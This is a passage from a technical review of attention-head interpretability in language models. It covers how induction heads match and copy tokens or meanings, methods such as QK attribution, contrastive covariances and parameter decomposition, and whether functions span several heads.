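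### Finding which heads carried the information

QK attribution explains one attention score of one head, so researchers first have to know which heads matter for a prediction. Kamath and colleagues find them with attribution graphs. Each node is a feature active on the prompt, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. Anthropic's earlier graphs treated attention patterns as given. They could show that a feature at one word had influenced the output, but not which heads carried the influence or why those heads attended to that word.

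Separating the heads is hard when two features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through the heads in between grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. For an edge from feature $g$ at position $j$ to feature $u$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

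$$\text{loading}_h = A^{(h)}_{t,j}\; a_g(j)\, a_u(t)\; v_u^\top W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} v_g$$

The head loading is large when the head attends from $t$ to $j$ and its OV circuit turns $g$ into $u$. The loadings identify the heads that carried the information, and QK attribution then shows why those heads attended where they did. With this method, however, the edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt researchers used to compute them.

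Others had already tried similar decompositions. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) reasoned that most query features should be irrelevant to most key features, so they trained a mask that keeps only the pairs that matter. Kamath and colleagues mainly added a way to connect such feature pairs to a trace of the whole prediction.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

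The method was applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The older graph for this prompt had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model copied the word.

The new graph shows how information about the first "Aunt" reaches "Sally". Most of the edges between the two tokens connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads, which act as the previous-token head does in the original circuit. Their attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with "title before a name" features at "Aunt", which also respond to words such as "Mr". So these heads seem to attend partly by content, not just by position. However,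 the analysis left out position, so it can't show how much of this attention "Aunt" would have received just for coming right before "Sally".

At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads copies "Sally" from earlier in the text into the prediction. Their attention scores for "Sally" are high partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose 3% to 10% of the model's heads, picking those with high loadings between the two tokens. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of those heads. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They needed so many heads partly because other heads seemed to compensate.

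This is good causal evidence because the intervention left the values unchanged. The heads could still have copied "Sally", but they no longer attended to it. The replacement names also suggest that the model was still predicting an aunt's name and had lost only the link to "Sally". But "Aunt" appears twice in the prompt, so an exact token match would have produced the same answer. The experiment shows that the category feature was necessary in this case, but it doesn't show that the heads would also connect "Aunt" with "Uncle".

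A longer name separates the two kinds of match. The researchers changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt at the second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The attention to "Sue" came partly from "Mary" features at the current position interacting with "token after Mary" features at "Sue", as in ordinary token induction. It also came from "name of aunt or uncle" features at the current position interacting with the same features at "Sue". The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak.

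The weak cross terms imply that the head makes at least two independent comparisons. The contributions form a two-by-two table, with the query features as rows and the key features as columns. If the head compared only one direction on each side, the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the two off-diagonal entries. That is impossible when both diagonal entries are strong and both off-diagonal entries are weak.

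The same heads therefore matched both the token and the category, so they don't fit neatly into a scheme that sorts heads into literal and fuzzy ones. A single setting for strictness doesn't describe them well either, because each property has its own weight. According to Kamath and colleagues, even two comparisons are a simplification. They saw several others, including a term pairing the query-side bias with general name features, which suggests that these heads favour names regardless of the current token.

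### Matching on a vowel sound

Words repeat exactly in the Aunt prompts, so *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of fuzzy induction. It presents a tool for inspecting attention heads on ordinary text. The tool scores each head for literal induction, shows the passages where the head attends most strongly, and computes attributions for any pair of tokens. The features come from a dictionary of 10 million.

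In a poem, one induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does some literal induction, such as attending from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". But it attends most strongly from the two tokens of "gleam", a word that hasn't appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

QK attribution shows which query and key features matched. The top pair joins a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the corresponding pair would join a query feature for "the current token is X" with a key feature for "token after X".

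Luger and colleagues also multiplied out the OV circuit to list pairs of features, one that the head reads at one position and one that it writes at the other. In the top pair, the head reads "the current token is a line break" and writes "say a line break", as a literal induction head would. So the head predicts a line break after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after a word with the same vowel. It doesn't suggest a rhyming word. They conclude that the fuzziness of this head lies entirely in the QK circuit.

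The feature labels suggest that the head matches sounds, but "gleam" and "dream" also share the letters "eam", so this pair alone can't show whether the head matches sound or spelling. A poem that rhymed "gleam" with "scheme" would be a better test.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match a word with its translation or antonym, or one kinship term with another, such as "aunt" with "uncle". Some match items by their position in a structure, such as the first items of two lists. The researchers also report that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely.

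The feature view predicts this trend across layers. A head can match only on properties that earlier layers have computed, and a language model needs several layers to compute word meanings from tokens. This supports one of the explanations that Olsson and colleagues offered for their translation head, that the head does something simple and the abstraction comes from its inputs. The head's weights still matter, because a state at "gleam" can hold both the token and the vowel, and the QK circuit determines which one the head matches on. The evidence for the trend is informal. Luger and colleagues don't report how many heads of each type they found in each layer, and their induction score can't measure how loosely a head matches because it counts only literal matches.

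In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already found similar matches without starting from a particular prompt. They trained pairs of detectors, one for the query and one for the key, to reproduce the attention patterns of existing heads. Some pairs performed induction on surnames, syllables within words that start with C or K, or words for directions. Roughly a thousand pairs accounted for nearly all the induction, however many pairs the researchers allowed. But the researchers struggled to reproduce the original patterns accurately with few active pairs, so the interpretable matches left much of the attention unexplained.

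### Whether the fuzziness is only in the match

The poetry head matches loosely but copies literally. Several other heads don't follow this pattern, so it can't be the general rule for attention, though not all of those heads are induction heads. If all fuzzy induction did follow it, the variants would differ only in their QK circuits, and one description of copying would cover them all.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the French prompt "Le contraire de "petit" est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), which it completes with "grand". In the attribution graph, features for "small" at "petit" feed into features for "large" at the end of the prompt, and a limited set of heads carries those edges. A head's loading on an edge is positive only if its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. So these heads change "small" to "large" as they move the information, rather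 than copying "small" for a later layer to reverse.

The heads' attention depended partly on "opposite" features at the current position. When the researchers suppressed these, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself, or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The intervention changed where the heads attended, so it confirms how the model triggers the reversal, while the evidence that the heads perform it comes from the loadings.

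The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reaches a similar conclusion from weights alone. The post tested 54 pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", by passing each word's early-layer state through the OV circuit of every head in 13 open models of 70 million to 3 billion parameters. In 11 of the models, at least one head appeared to map words to their opposites. The best head in Pythia-1b ranked the listed opposite first for a little over 60% of the words, and some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". The largest eigenvalues of these heads' OV matrices tended to have negative real parts, whereas Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive ones in copying heads. A negative eigenvalue reverses a direction, as a map from "hot" to "cold" might be expected to do.

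The author also tested whether models use these heads by replacing each head's output with its average on a list of opposites. In two of the four models tested, the top-scoring antonym head had the largest effect. Some other heads mapped a word to everything in its category, so that "north" raised "north", "south", "east" and "west". The author calls these category induction heads, but identified them only by their OV circuits and didn't test whether they match earlier context.

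The same relation can appear in either the QK circuit or the OV circuit of a head. Suppose a text contains "cold drinks" and later reaches "hot". An induction head that matches antonyms would attend to "drinks" and copy it, so the reversal is in the QK circuit. An antonym head that attended to "cold" would raise the logit of "hot", so the reversal is in the OV circuit. Calling both of them antonym heads would hide this difference, which is a good argument for naming the features in each circuit.

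Other heads make a loose match and copy nothing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether "the color of a banana is yellow" is true, certain heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" if the two fit. They then write something like "plausible property", not a feature for bananas or yellowness. Other heads attend when the colour is wrong and write "discordant statement". Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of both sets of heads, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. These heads match as abstractly as any fuzzy induction head, so an abstract match isn't enough to make a head an induction head, which must also use what it finds to predict the same thing.

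Concept induction heads are a harder case because they do copy. In Feucht and colleagues' translation experiment, these heads copied a word's meaning rather than a token, so what they match can't be their only difference from literal induction heads. Olah's scheme can still describe them because its Y can be any feature, including "child". Just as the poetry head turns "line break" into "say a line break", a concept head would turn "child" into "say something that means child".

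The feature view works better with two lists, one of the properties that a head matches and one of the properties that it copies. Either list can be literal or abstract, so fuzzy matching describes the poetry head but not every variant. The translation head in Olsson and colleagues' study, which scores high on prefix matching and low on copying, is easier to describe with two lists than as "fuzzy".

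The two lists may not be independent. Jermyn and colleagues trained a kind of dictionary whose features combine what moves between positions with the heads that move it. These features were somewhat easier to interpret than ordinary dictionary features passed through a single head, which they took as weak evidence that matching and copying are linked. When they forced this dictionary to use features chosen without regard to attention, the results were harder to interpret and, in most settings, no more accurate. This suggests that models tend to use particular matches for particular content, so listing each side separately may miss some of the structure, even though the QK and OV weights are separate.

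### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

Every dictionary leaves some error, and the error can occur at the step that matters most. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attend to whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature. When they tried to trace how the model had worked out which answer was correct, error terms hid the inputs from other tokens. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also list this as a limitation of attribution graphs in a joint report by five research organisations. They say some graphs contain too much error to follow the important paths.

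Even when the error is small, the features may not be the ones the model uses. The same report describes features that models appear to use to find a rhyme for "bent". Some promote words that end in "-nt", some promote words that end in "-en" or "-es", and others are for the whole rhyme. The researchers can't tell whether the model combines several rough clues or training the dictionary split one property into pieces. The same uncertainty applies to the vowel features in the poetry head.

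A different problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores, while the largest terms in a score may be shared by every candidate, as the Patel example shows. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at all positions, including negative ones that push attention away, but they have to inspect them by hand to find out why a head didn't attend to an alternative. Luger and colleagues likewise examined one pair of tokens at a time. A head might attend to an exact match when there is one and to a looser match otherwise, by giving exact matches higher scores. Such a rule would connect literal and fuzzy induction, but attributions for one pair of tokens wouldn't reveal it.

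The results also come from a handful of prompts, mostly in one model. Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. In HeadVis, for example, attributions for one head suggested that it links the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

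Literal induction is therefore oddly hard to describe by features. The original circuit follows one short rule, but listing it as feature pairs takes an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the list doesn't show that the entries share a pattern. Olah's prev(X) and say(X) express the pattern, but only by adding a rule that applies to every X. Luger and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that give each feature a single output direction. These methods split copying into many features, though it may be better to treat it as one behaviour.

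### Finding matched properties without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, avoid the dictionary. They choose a property and collect many examples of a query $q$ with two keys. One key, $k_+$, matches the query on that property and the other, $k_-$, doesn't, while everything else stays the same as far as possible. They then compute

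$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big]$$

The product $q\,k^\top$ is a table of every query coordinate multiplied by every key coordinate. Averaging the difference between the two keys' products cancels whatever the keys have in common and leaves the part of the interaction that depends on the chosen property. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions, gives the property's directions in the queries and the matching directions in the keys. The number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the property occupies.

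They tried the method on Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one task, the prompt listed items from several categories and then asked for one category, and they examined the heads that attend to the items in that category. One direction was enough to represent each of the five categories, which were fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Swapping the category components of two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, moved attention from one item to the other much more than swapping random components did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use properties that the five directions don't capture.

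Another task is closer to induction. Each prompt listed nine items and the box each was in, such as jam in box Z, followed by a question about where one of them was. Some heads found the right box partly by the item's identity and partly by its place in the order. Identity usually took up 9 or 10 dimensions and order 2 or 3. Changing either component moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. As in the Mary Sue prompt, two independent matches contributed within the same head, but here the evidence comes from a thousand test prompts.

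Lee and colleagues can also divide a score into a part due to identity, a part due to order and an unexplained remainder. Much like the error terms in QK attribution, the remainder shows how much of the score the chosen properties don't account for.

The main disadvantage is that a researcher has to guess the property in advance. Researchers probably wouldn't have tested for a vowel sound before a dictionary suggested it. Even a successful guess may not match how the model divides properties. Lee and colleagues studied small trained heads whose true properties they knew, and these heads sometimes split one property into independent parts. When the properties needed more dimensions than a head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered their true dimensions.

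The two methods would work well together on the poetry head. QK attribution has already suggested a property. The next step would be to test that property over many poems by contrasting line endings that share a vowel with endings that don't. Pairs such as "gleam" and "scheme" would also show whether the head responds to the sound or the spelling.

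## The case for units that cut across heads

Describing a head by the features it matches and copies still treats the head as a natural part of the model. But designers fix the number of heads before training begins. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, each 64 dimensions wide, and nobody chose 12 because language calls for 12 kinds of attention. The layer also adds its heads' outputs together before any later layer reads them:

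$$\text{Attn}(x)_t = \sum_h \sum_{j \le t} A^{(h)}_{t,j}\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, x_j$$

Later layers receive the heads' outputs only as a sum, and training rewards only good predictions, so a model can learn to use one head for several functions or spread one function across several heads. On this view, the architecture sets the division into heads, which need not match the division into functions, so heads are the wrong units to classify as token, concept or fuzzy.

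The head isn't a completely arbitrary unit, though. It has one set of attention weights at each position, so everything it copies to that position comes from the same places in the same proportions. This gives some reason to expect a job that needs its own attention pattern to have its own head.

### Three behaviours in two heads

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe attention superposition as a state in which a single behaviour is spread over several heads and a single head contributes to several behaviours. They compare it to how a layer of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons.

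As a toy example, suppose a layer has only two heads, and each can write just one number. The layer has to signal three kinds of match: a closing bracket with its opening bracket, a verb with its subject, and a surname with an earlier mention of the same person. Head 1 writes $a$, head 2 writes $b$, and three neurons in the next layer combine the two numbers.

| Event | $a$ | $b$ | $\max(0, a-b)$ | $\max(0, b-a)$ | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ |
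|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Surname | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to exactly one event, so two heads are enough for three behaviours. The scheme depends on the events not coinciding, because a token that was both a bracket and a verb would produce the same signal as a surname. Someone who studied head 1 alone would see it attend from brackets and from surnames, with no obvious connection between the two. Ablating head 1 would also be misleading, because the surname signal would change from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and the next layer would respond as if a verb had been matched to its subject.

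Luger and colleagues point out that a real head can write unrelated results in different directions, which later layers can tell apart without help from any other head. A single neuron can't do this, because it writes in only one direction. So a head with several behaviours isn't necessarily in superposition, and neither is a behaviour shared by several heads. Some researchers use "superposition" only for layers that implement more behaviours than they have heads, like the one in the table.

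### Several jobs in one head

Luger and colleagues used their tool HeadVis to examine a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that they already knew from a study of how the model decides where to break lines. In that task, the head attends from one line break to an earlier one and helps to compute the width of the line. They found that on ordinary text it also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours account for most of the examples they looked at.

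The head might still represent different tokens similarly, in which case the three behaviours would be one. To check, the researchers took the pairs of tokens between which the head moved the most information and collected its queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters along the first few directions for the queries, the keys and the outputs.

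The researchers treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not a test, because vectors can differ widely in directions that don't affect the attention score, and behaviours can overlap in the main directions but separate in others. A better test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and check that together they reproduce the original. Still, the clusters and the token patterns agree, and this is probably the clearest published case of one head with unrelated jobs. Assembling a word requires attending from its last piece to its first, so ablating this head to study line breaks could also disturb the word meanings that concept heads copy.

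Another head in the same study may be a case where it would be easy to make the opposite mistake and count too many jobs. It helps the model choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also responds to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue, with different features active in each case. However, its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, and its key weights bring together features that are almost unrelated in the residual stream. The features that land near "correct answer" all mark some piece of content as the relevant one. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general job, though they aren't fully convinced.

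The same comparison would be useful for the heads that complete "Aunt Mary Sue", which match both the token "Mary" and the category of aunts and uncles. These heads have one broad rule if their key weights combine the token and category features, or two matching rules that share a copying circuit if the weights keep those features separate. The weak cross terms between the token and category features favour two rules.

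### One job over many heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups of heads using only the weights. The method relies on the singular vectors of each matrix, which come in pairs, one direction that the matrix reads and one that it writes, with a strength for each pair. Two heads can communicate if the later one reads strongly from the directions to which the earlier one writes. For a writer with matrix $W$ and a reader with matrix $R$, Wang measures this as

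$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}, \qquad C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. The share of the reader's squared strength in its $k$-th reading direction is $p_k$, the share of the writer's in its $\ell$-th writing direction is $q_\ell$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two. Elhage and colleagues had used the same score for a few pairs of heads. To see which heads feed another head's keys, $R$ is the later head's QK matrix and $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix.

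Wang scored every possible pair in GPT-2 small, kept the 1,051 unusually strong connections between heads, and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's induction heads. To find out what the community does, Wang froze the heads' outputs at their average values and measured the induction gain, which is how much lower the model's loss is on the second copy of 128 random tokens than on the first.

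| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Share of the induction gain lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Their whole community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads, with the same number in each layer (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

The random sets show that freezing a fifth of the heads in the same layers is not enough by itself to stop a model from copying. Wang reports similar results from the same kind of ablation in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Freezing the other members of the community one at a time has little effect, and Wang concludes that they hold redundant machinery for induction.

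That is plausible, but the heads in a community don't have to do the same thing. Wang grouped them by how strongly they connect, which favours heads that supply the induction heads with information. Freezing all the heads that supply this information would stop the copying even if none of them copied anything. Freezing only the other 25 heads, and checking whether the five induction heads still attend to the right tokens, would help to distinguish heads that supply the induction heads from heads that can copy in their place. The 60.8% figure also gives some support to the head view, since 5 of the model's 144 heads account for most of its copying.

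Wang also tried a unit that ignores heads. The method finds directions in the residual stream that matrices throughout the model read or write strongly, then picks the two most closely tied to a token's position. Deleting those two directions from the stream in GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the induction gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. In Pythia-6.9B it removed 89.5% of the gain but raised the loss by 8.6 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the damaged Pythia model has lost nearly all its ability to predict text, and its failure to copy is weak evidence about induction.

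A different kind of evidence comes from changing what the architecture offers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a module that copies directly at the end of the model:

1. The module compares the model's final state at the current position with its final states at all positions so far, using a query and keys as an attention head does. This gives each position a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$.
2. It adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token, so a token that occurs in several well-matched places gets a high probability.
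3. The model assigns a probability to copying at all, and the module can decline if it finds nothing suitable. Together these give a gate $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1.
4. The final prediction for a token $v$ mixes the ordinary prediction with the copied one:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t \sum_{\tau \le t:\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the module adds about 0.5% to the parameters and 3% to the computation. The rest of the model then relies on fewer induction heads than an ordinary model does. So the number of induction heads a model develops depends on what else can do the copying.

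This supports the idea that it is incidental which heads perform a function. It is weaker evidence that ordinary models spread the function across heads. The displaced heads may not copy at all, or they may copy too weakly to count as induction heads. The module also works much like one very wide attention head, which made it a suitable place for some of the copying to develop during training.

### Splitting a layer into thousands of small heads

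If heads are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find better ones. He and colleagues train a replacement for each attention layer, which they call low-rank sparse attention:

1. The replacement receives the same input as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output.
2. It has far more heads, about 6,000 per layer for Pythia-160M, where the original has 12, and about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the original has 32.
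3. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction. Its activation at position $t$ is the single number $z_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, w_v^\top x_j$, where $w_v$ is the direction it reads.
4. Only the most active small heads contribute at each position, 64 in the first model and 128 in the second.

One direction per small head was not enough for the queries and keys, so they keep their original width, and small heads in groups of 64 or 128 share the same queries and keys.

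One of the resulting units performs induction for the word "you". If the current word, such as "thank" or "with", was followed by "you" earlier in the text, the unit attends to that "you" and makes "you" more likely as the next word. Other units perform induction for surnames, abbreviations or Italian text.

He and colleagues then worked out how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each unit. For about half of the units, a single head supplies over 90%. About a quarter need two heads to reach that level, and the rest need three or more. (Elsewhere the paper says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which doesn't fit this breakdown.)

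The "you" unit draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, 5.0 and 5.7. However, the researchers also measured each original head's effect on induction as a whole, and head 5.0 scored 4.00 while head 5.7 scored only 0.62. Plain induction in this model is therefore fairly concentrated, even though the small part handled by the "you" unit is split between two heads. Both heads also do recognisable induction on their own. Luger and colleagues say a convincing case of superposition would be a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

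The replacement leaves about 11% of the variation in a layer's output unexplained in one of the paper's comparisons, and it has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces. Most of its small heads are never active, so much of its computation is wasted. Besides plain induction, the published examples include a unit that suppresses the repetition of an earlier subject, which is close to anti-induction, but none that copies whole-word meanings or matches several tokens. The researchers also failed to find pairs of units that connect across layers the way a previous-token head and an induction head do, so the method has recovered pieces of the induction circuit's second step without linking them to the first.

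### Features that borrow several heads

Jermyn and colleagues keep the model's own attention patterns but let each feature combine them. Their multi-token transcoder works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the state at each position $j$ into feature activations $a_f(j)$, as a sparse autoencoder does.
2. Each feature has its own fixed weight $\ell_{f,h}$ for every head $h$ in the layer. It uses them to mix the heads' attention patterns into one pattern, which moves the activation to position $t$:

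$$z_f(t) = \sum_{j \le t} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A^{(h)}_{t,j}\Big)\, a_f(j)$$

3. A decoder turns the moved activations into a prediction of the layer's output.

The sum over $h$ also includes an artificial head that attends only to the current position, for information that doesn't need to move.

Some of the 100,000 features on an 18-layer model are induction features that rely mainly on heads already known to do induction. Many of these features have nearly identical weights on the heads, so they share an attention pattern and differ in what they copy. A separate group of features performs induction in computer code.

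To test for superposition, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers took this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread over heads. The comparison somewhat favours the version whose features can mix heads, because a weighted mixture can produce attention patterns that no single head has. This flexibility would lower the error even if most jobs were each done by a single head. Luger and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jermyn's, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

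A job may also be spread across layers, in which case any unit confined to a single layer would miss part of it. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error.

The main drawback of multi-token transcoders for studying variants of induction is that they take the attention patterns as given. They can't show whether a head attended to a token because one earlier token matched, because three did, or because the meanings were similar. They could in principle separate features that copy tokens from features that copy meanings, but the researchers describe only plain induction features. The researchers call their results preliminary and report them as comparisons between versions of the method, so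 it is hard to say how much of a layer the transcoder misses. Multi-token transcoders are also more cumbersome to train than ordinary autoencoders because they need whole passages rather than single positions.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Singular vectors already divide a weight matrix into simple pieces, but those pieces have to be at right angles to one another, and there can't be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. A model has no reason to arrange its mechanisms so neatly. Parameter decomposition removes both restrictions and chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's predictions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters:

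1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, where a piece reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. A remainder makes up any difference from the original matrix.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken the unimportant pieces in many combinations and check that the predictions stay the same. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
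4. Penalise the decomposition for needing many pieces at once, and for pieces that are important on many tokens.

The damaging combinations matter because two pieces might cancel each other out. Removing both would then change nothing, but removing only one would show that the model uses them. The finished decomposition had about 10,000 working pieces and needed about 205 of them at each token.

The method treats the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix, and does the same for the key weights, so a piece can extend over several heads, and most do. The clearest example is previous-token behaviour, the first step of the induction circuit. One head in the second layer counts as a previous-token head by the usual measure, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But other heads in the layer also attend to that token, and the same pair of pieces, one in the queries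 and one in the keys, produces this behaviour in all of them. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

The two pieces are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they act more like a constant preference for nearby positions than like a detector. That generality makes it unsurprising that several heads share them. The heads also seem to copy different information from the previous token, though the evidence for this is weak. If they do, they share a rule for where to attend but divide up what to copy, and an induction head that drew on all of them would have more information about the preceding token than one head could supply.

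Another query piece is more selective and less spread out across heads. It becomes important mainly when a verb such as "is" or "seems" follows "it" or "there". Nearly all its weight lies in two heads, with more in one than in the other. The number of heads that share a job therefore varies even within one layer.

The decomposition loses a good deal of accuracy. The original model has a loss of 2.71, but with only the important pieces switched on, the loss rises to about 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The predictions also break down if the optimiser has long enough to look for damaging combinations. The method takes a lot of computation because every check runs the whole model with altered weights. None of the three attention behaviours the paper examines is induction. An earlier version of the method did find induction heads, but in a toy model trained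 specifically to do induction.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the method practical for larger models by tying each piece of the weights to a feature:

1. A sparse encoder finds features in the residual stream.
2. Each feature also acts as the switch for one piece of the weight matrix, so the piece is on only when the feature is active.
3. Training requires the active pieces to reproduce the output of that one matrix, and the features to reproduce the stream.

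This avoids running the rest of the model for every check. For pieces of a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model could usually pick out the example that didn't belong with a piece's other examples, scoring 0.62 where guessing gives 0.20. Pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored no better than guessing. But Cao and colleagues drop the tests with damaging combinations, so they have less assurance that an inactive piece is unused. In their main comparisons, they trained on 2 billion tokens for each matrix.

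They also decomposed a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method recovered an induction piece inside head 5.5 and a piece inside head 3.0 that detects repeated names. Both send information to a later head that steers attention away from the repeated name. Each piece lies within a single head, so this is better evidence that a head is too large a unit than that one job can span several heads. The names in this task are usually single tokens, so the circuit can't show whether a separate piece copies meanings.

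### How wide a unit of induction has to be

Methods that limit each unit to one input direction and one output direction split induction into many pieces, such as the unit for "you", and lose the rule that the pieces share. Lists of feature pairs have the same problem. He and colleagues found that their replacement layers became much less accurate when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They suggest that matching in induction may need many dimensions because a unit has to recognise many different preceding tokens.

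Jermyn and colleagues found groups of features in a continuous range of sizes. They had expected simple associations to form many small groups and copying to form a few large ones. Luger and colleagues suspect that narrow units can't reproduce every real head, and that some natural units may be nearly as wide as a head. A unit that captured all of plain induction might then look much like an induction head, or like a few of them merged.

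The case for units that cut across heads is stronger where one head seems to do two kinds of copying. Feucht and colleagues found a few heads in each model that rank high for both token and concept copying, and the concept lens they built from 80 heads worked about as well with only its 256 strongest directions. If heads are the real units, splitting the weights of the layers that contain these shared heads should leave both kinds of copying in the same pieces. Otherwise, some pieces should copy tokens and others meanings, and removing one set from a shared head should leave the other kind of copying intact.

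## Do token copying and concept copying come apart?

Researchers can agree that language models copy both tokens and meanings but disagree about whether separate mechanisms do this. If the mechanisms are separate, a head that copies the token "card" differs in kind from one that copies the meaning of "cardinals", and a model could have either kind without the other. If they are two ends of a single mechanism, heads range from copying exact tokens to copying whole meanings, with many in between, and the labels "token head" and "concept head" are much less useful.

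### What a double dissociation can prove

The main evidence for two mechanisms is a double dissociation, in which removing one part of a system impairs task A but not task B, and removing another part does the reverse. Feucht and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7b, where the two tasks were translation and copying nonsense text.

This rules out a pool of interchangeable heads, but heads could still range gradually from token copying to concept copying. For example, eleven heads numbered from 0 to 10 could each contribute to both tasks, with head $i$ contributing $10 - i$ units to token copying and $i$ units to concept copying. Each task would start with 55 units, and there would be no natural dividing line between token heads and concept heads.

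| Heads removed | Token copying left | Concept copying left |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 51% | 95% |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 95% | 51% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 73% | 73% |

The top two rows show a double dissociation, which looks perfect if a task succeeds whenever at least 60% of its units remain. Three of the four models also show a negative correlation between the two copying scores. Neither result settles whether a model has two distinct kinds of head, because this example produces both, with a correlation of exactly −1. The bottom row is more informative, since a model with two distinct kinds should have few heads in the middle of the rankings to remove. Feucht and colleagues removed heads from the top of each ranking, so their ablations don't isolate those middle heads.

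Their way of choosing heads also makes half of the result unsurprising. They chose the token heads for copying random tokens and then tested them on copying nonsense, which is nearly the same task. The other half is more impressive because they chose the concept heads on names repeated word for word, yet these heads also mattered for translation.

### Heads and models that blur the split

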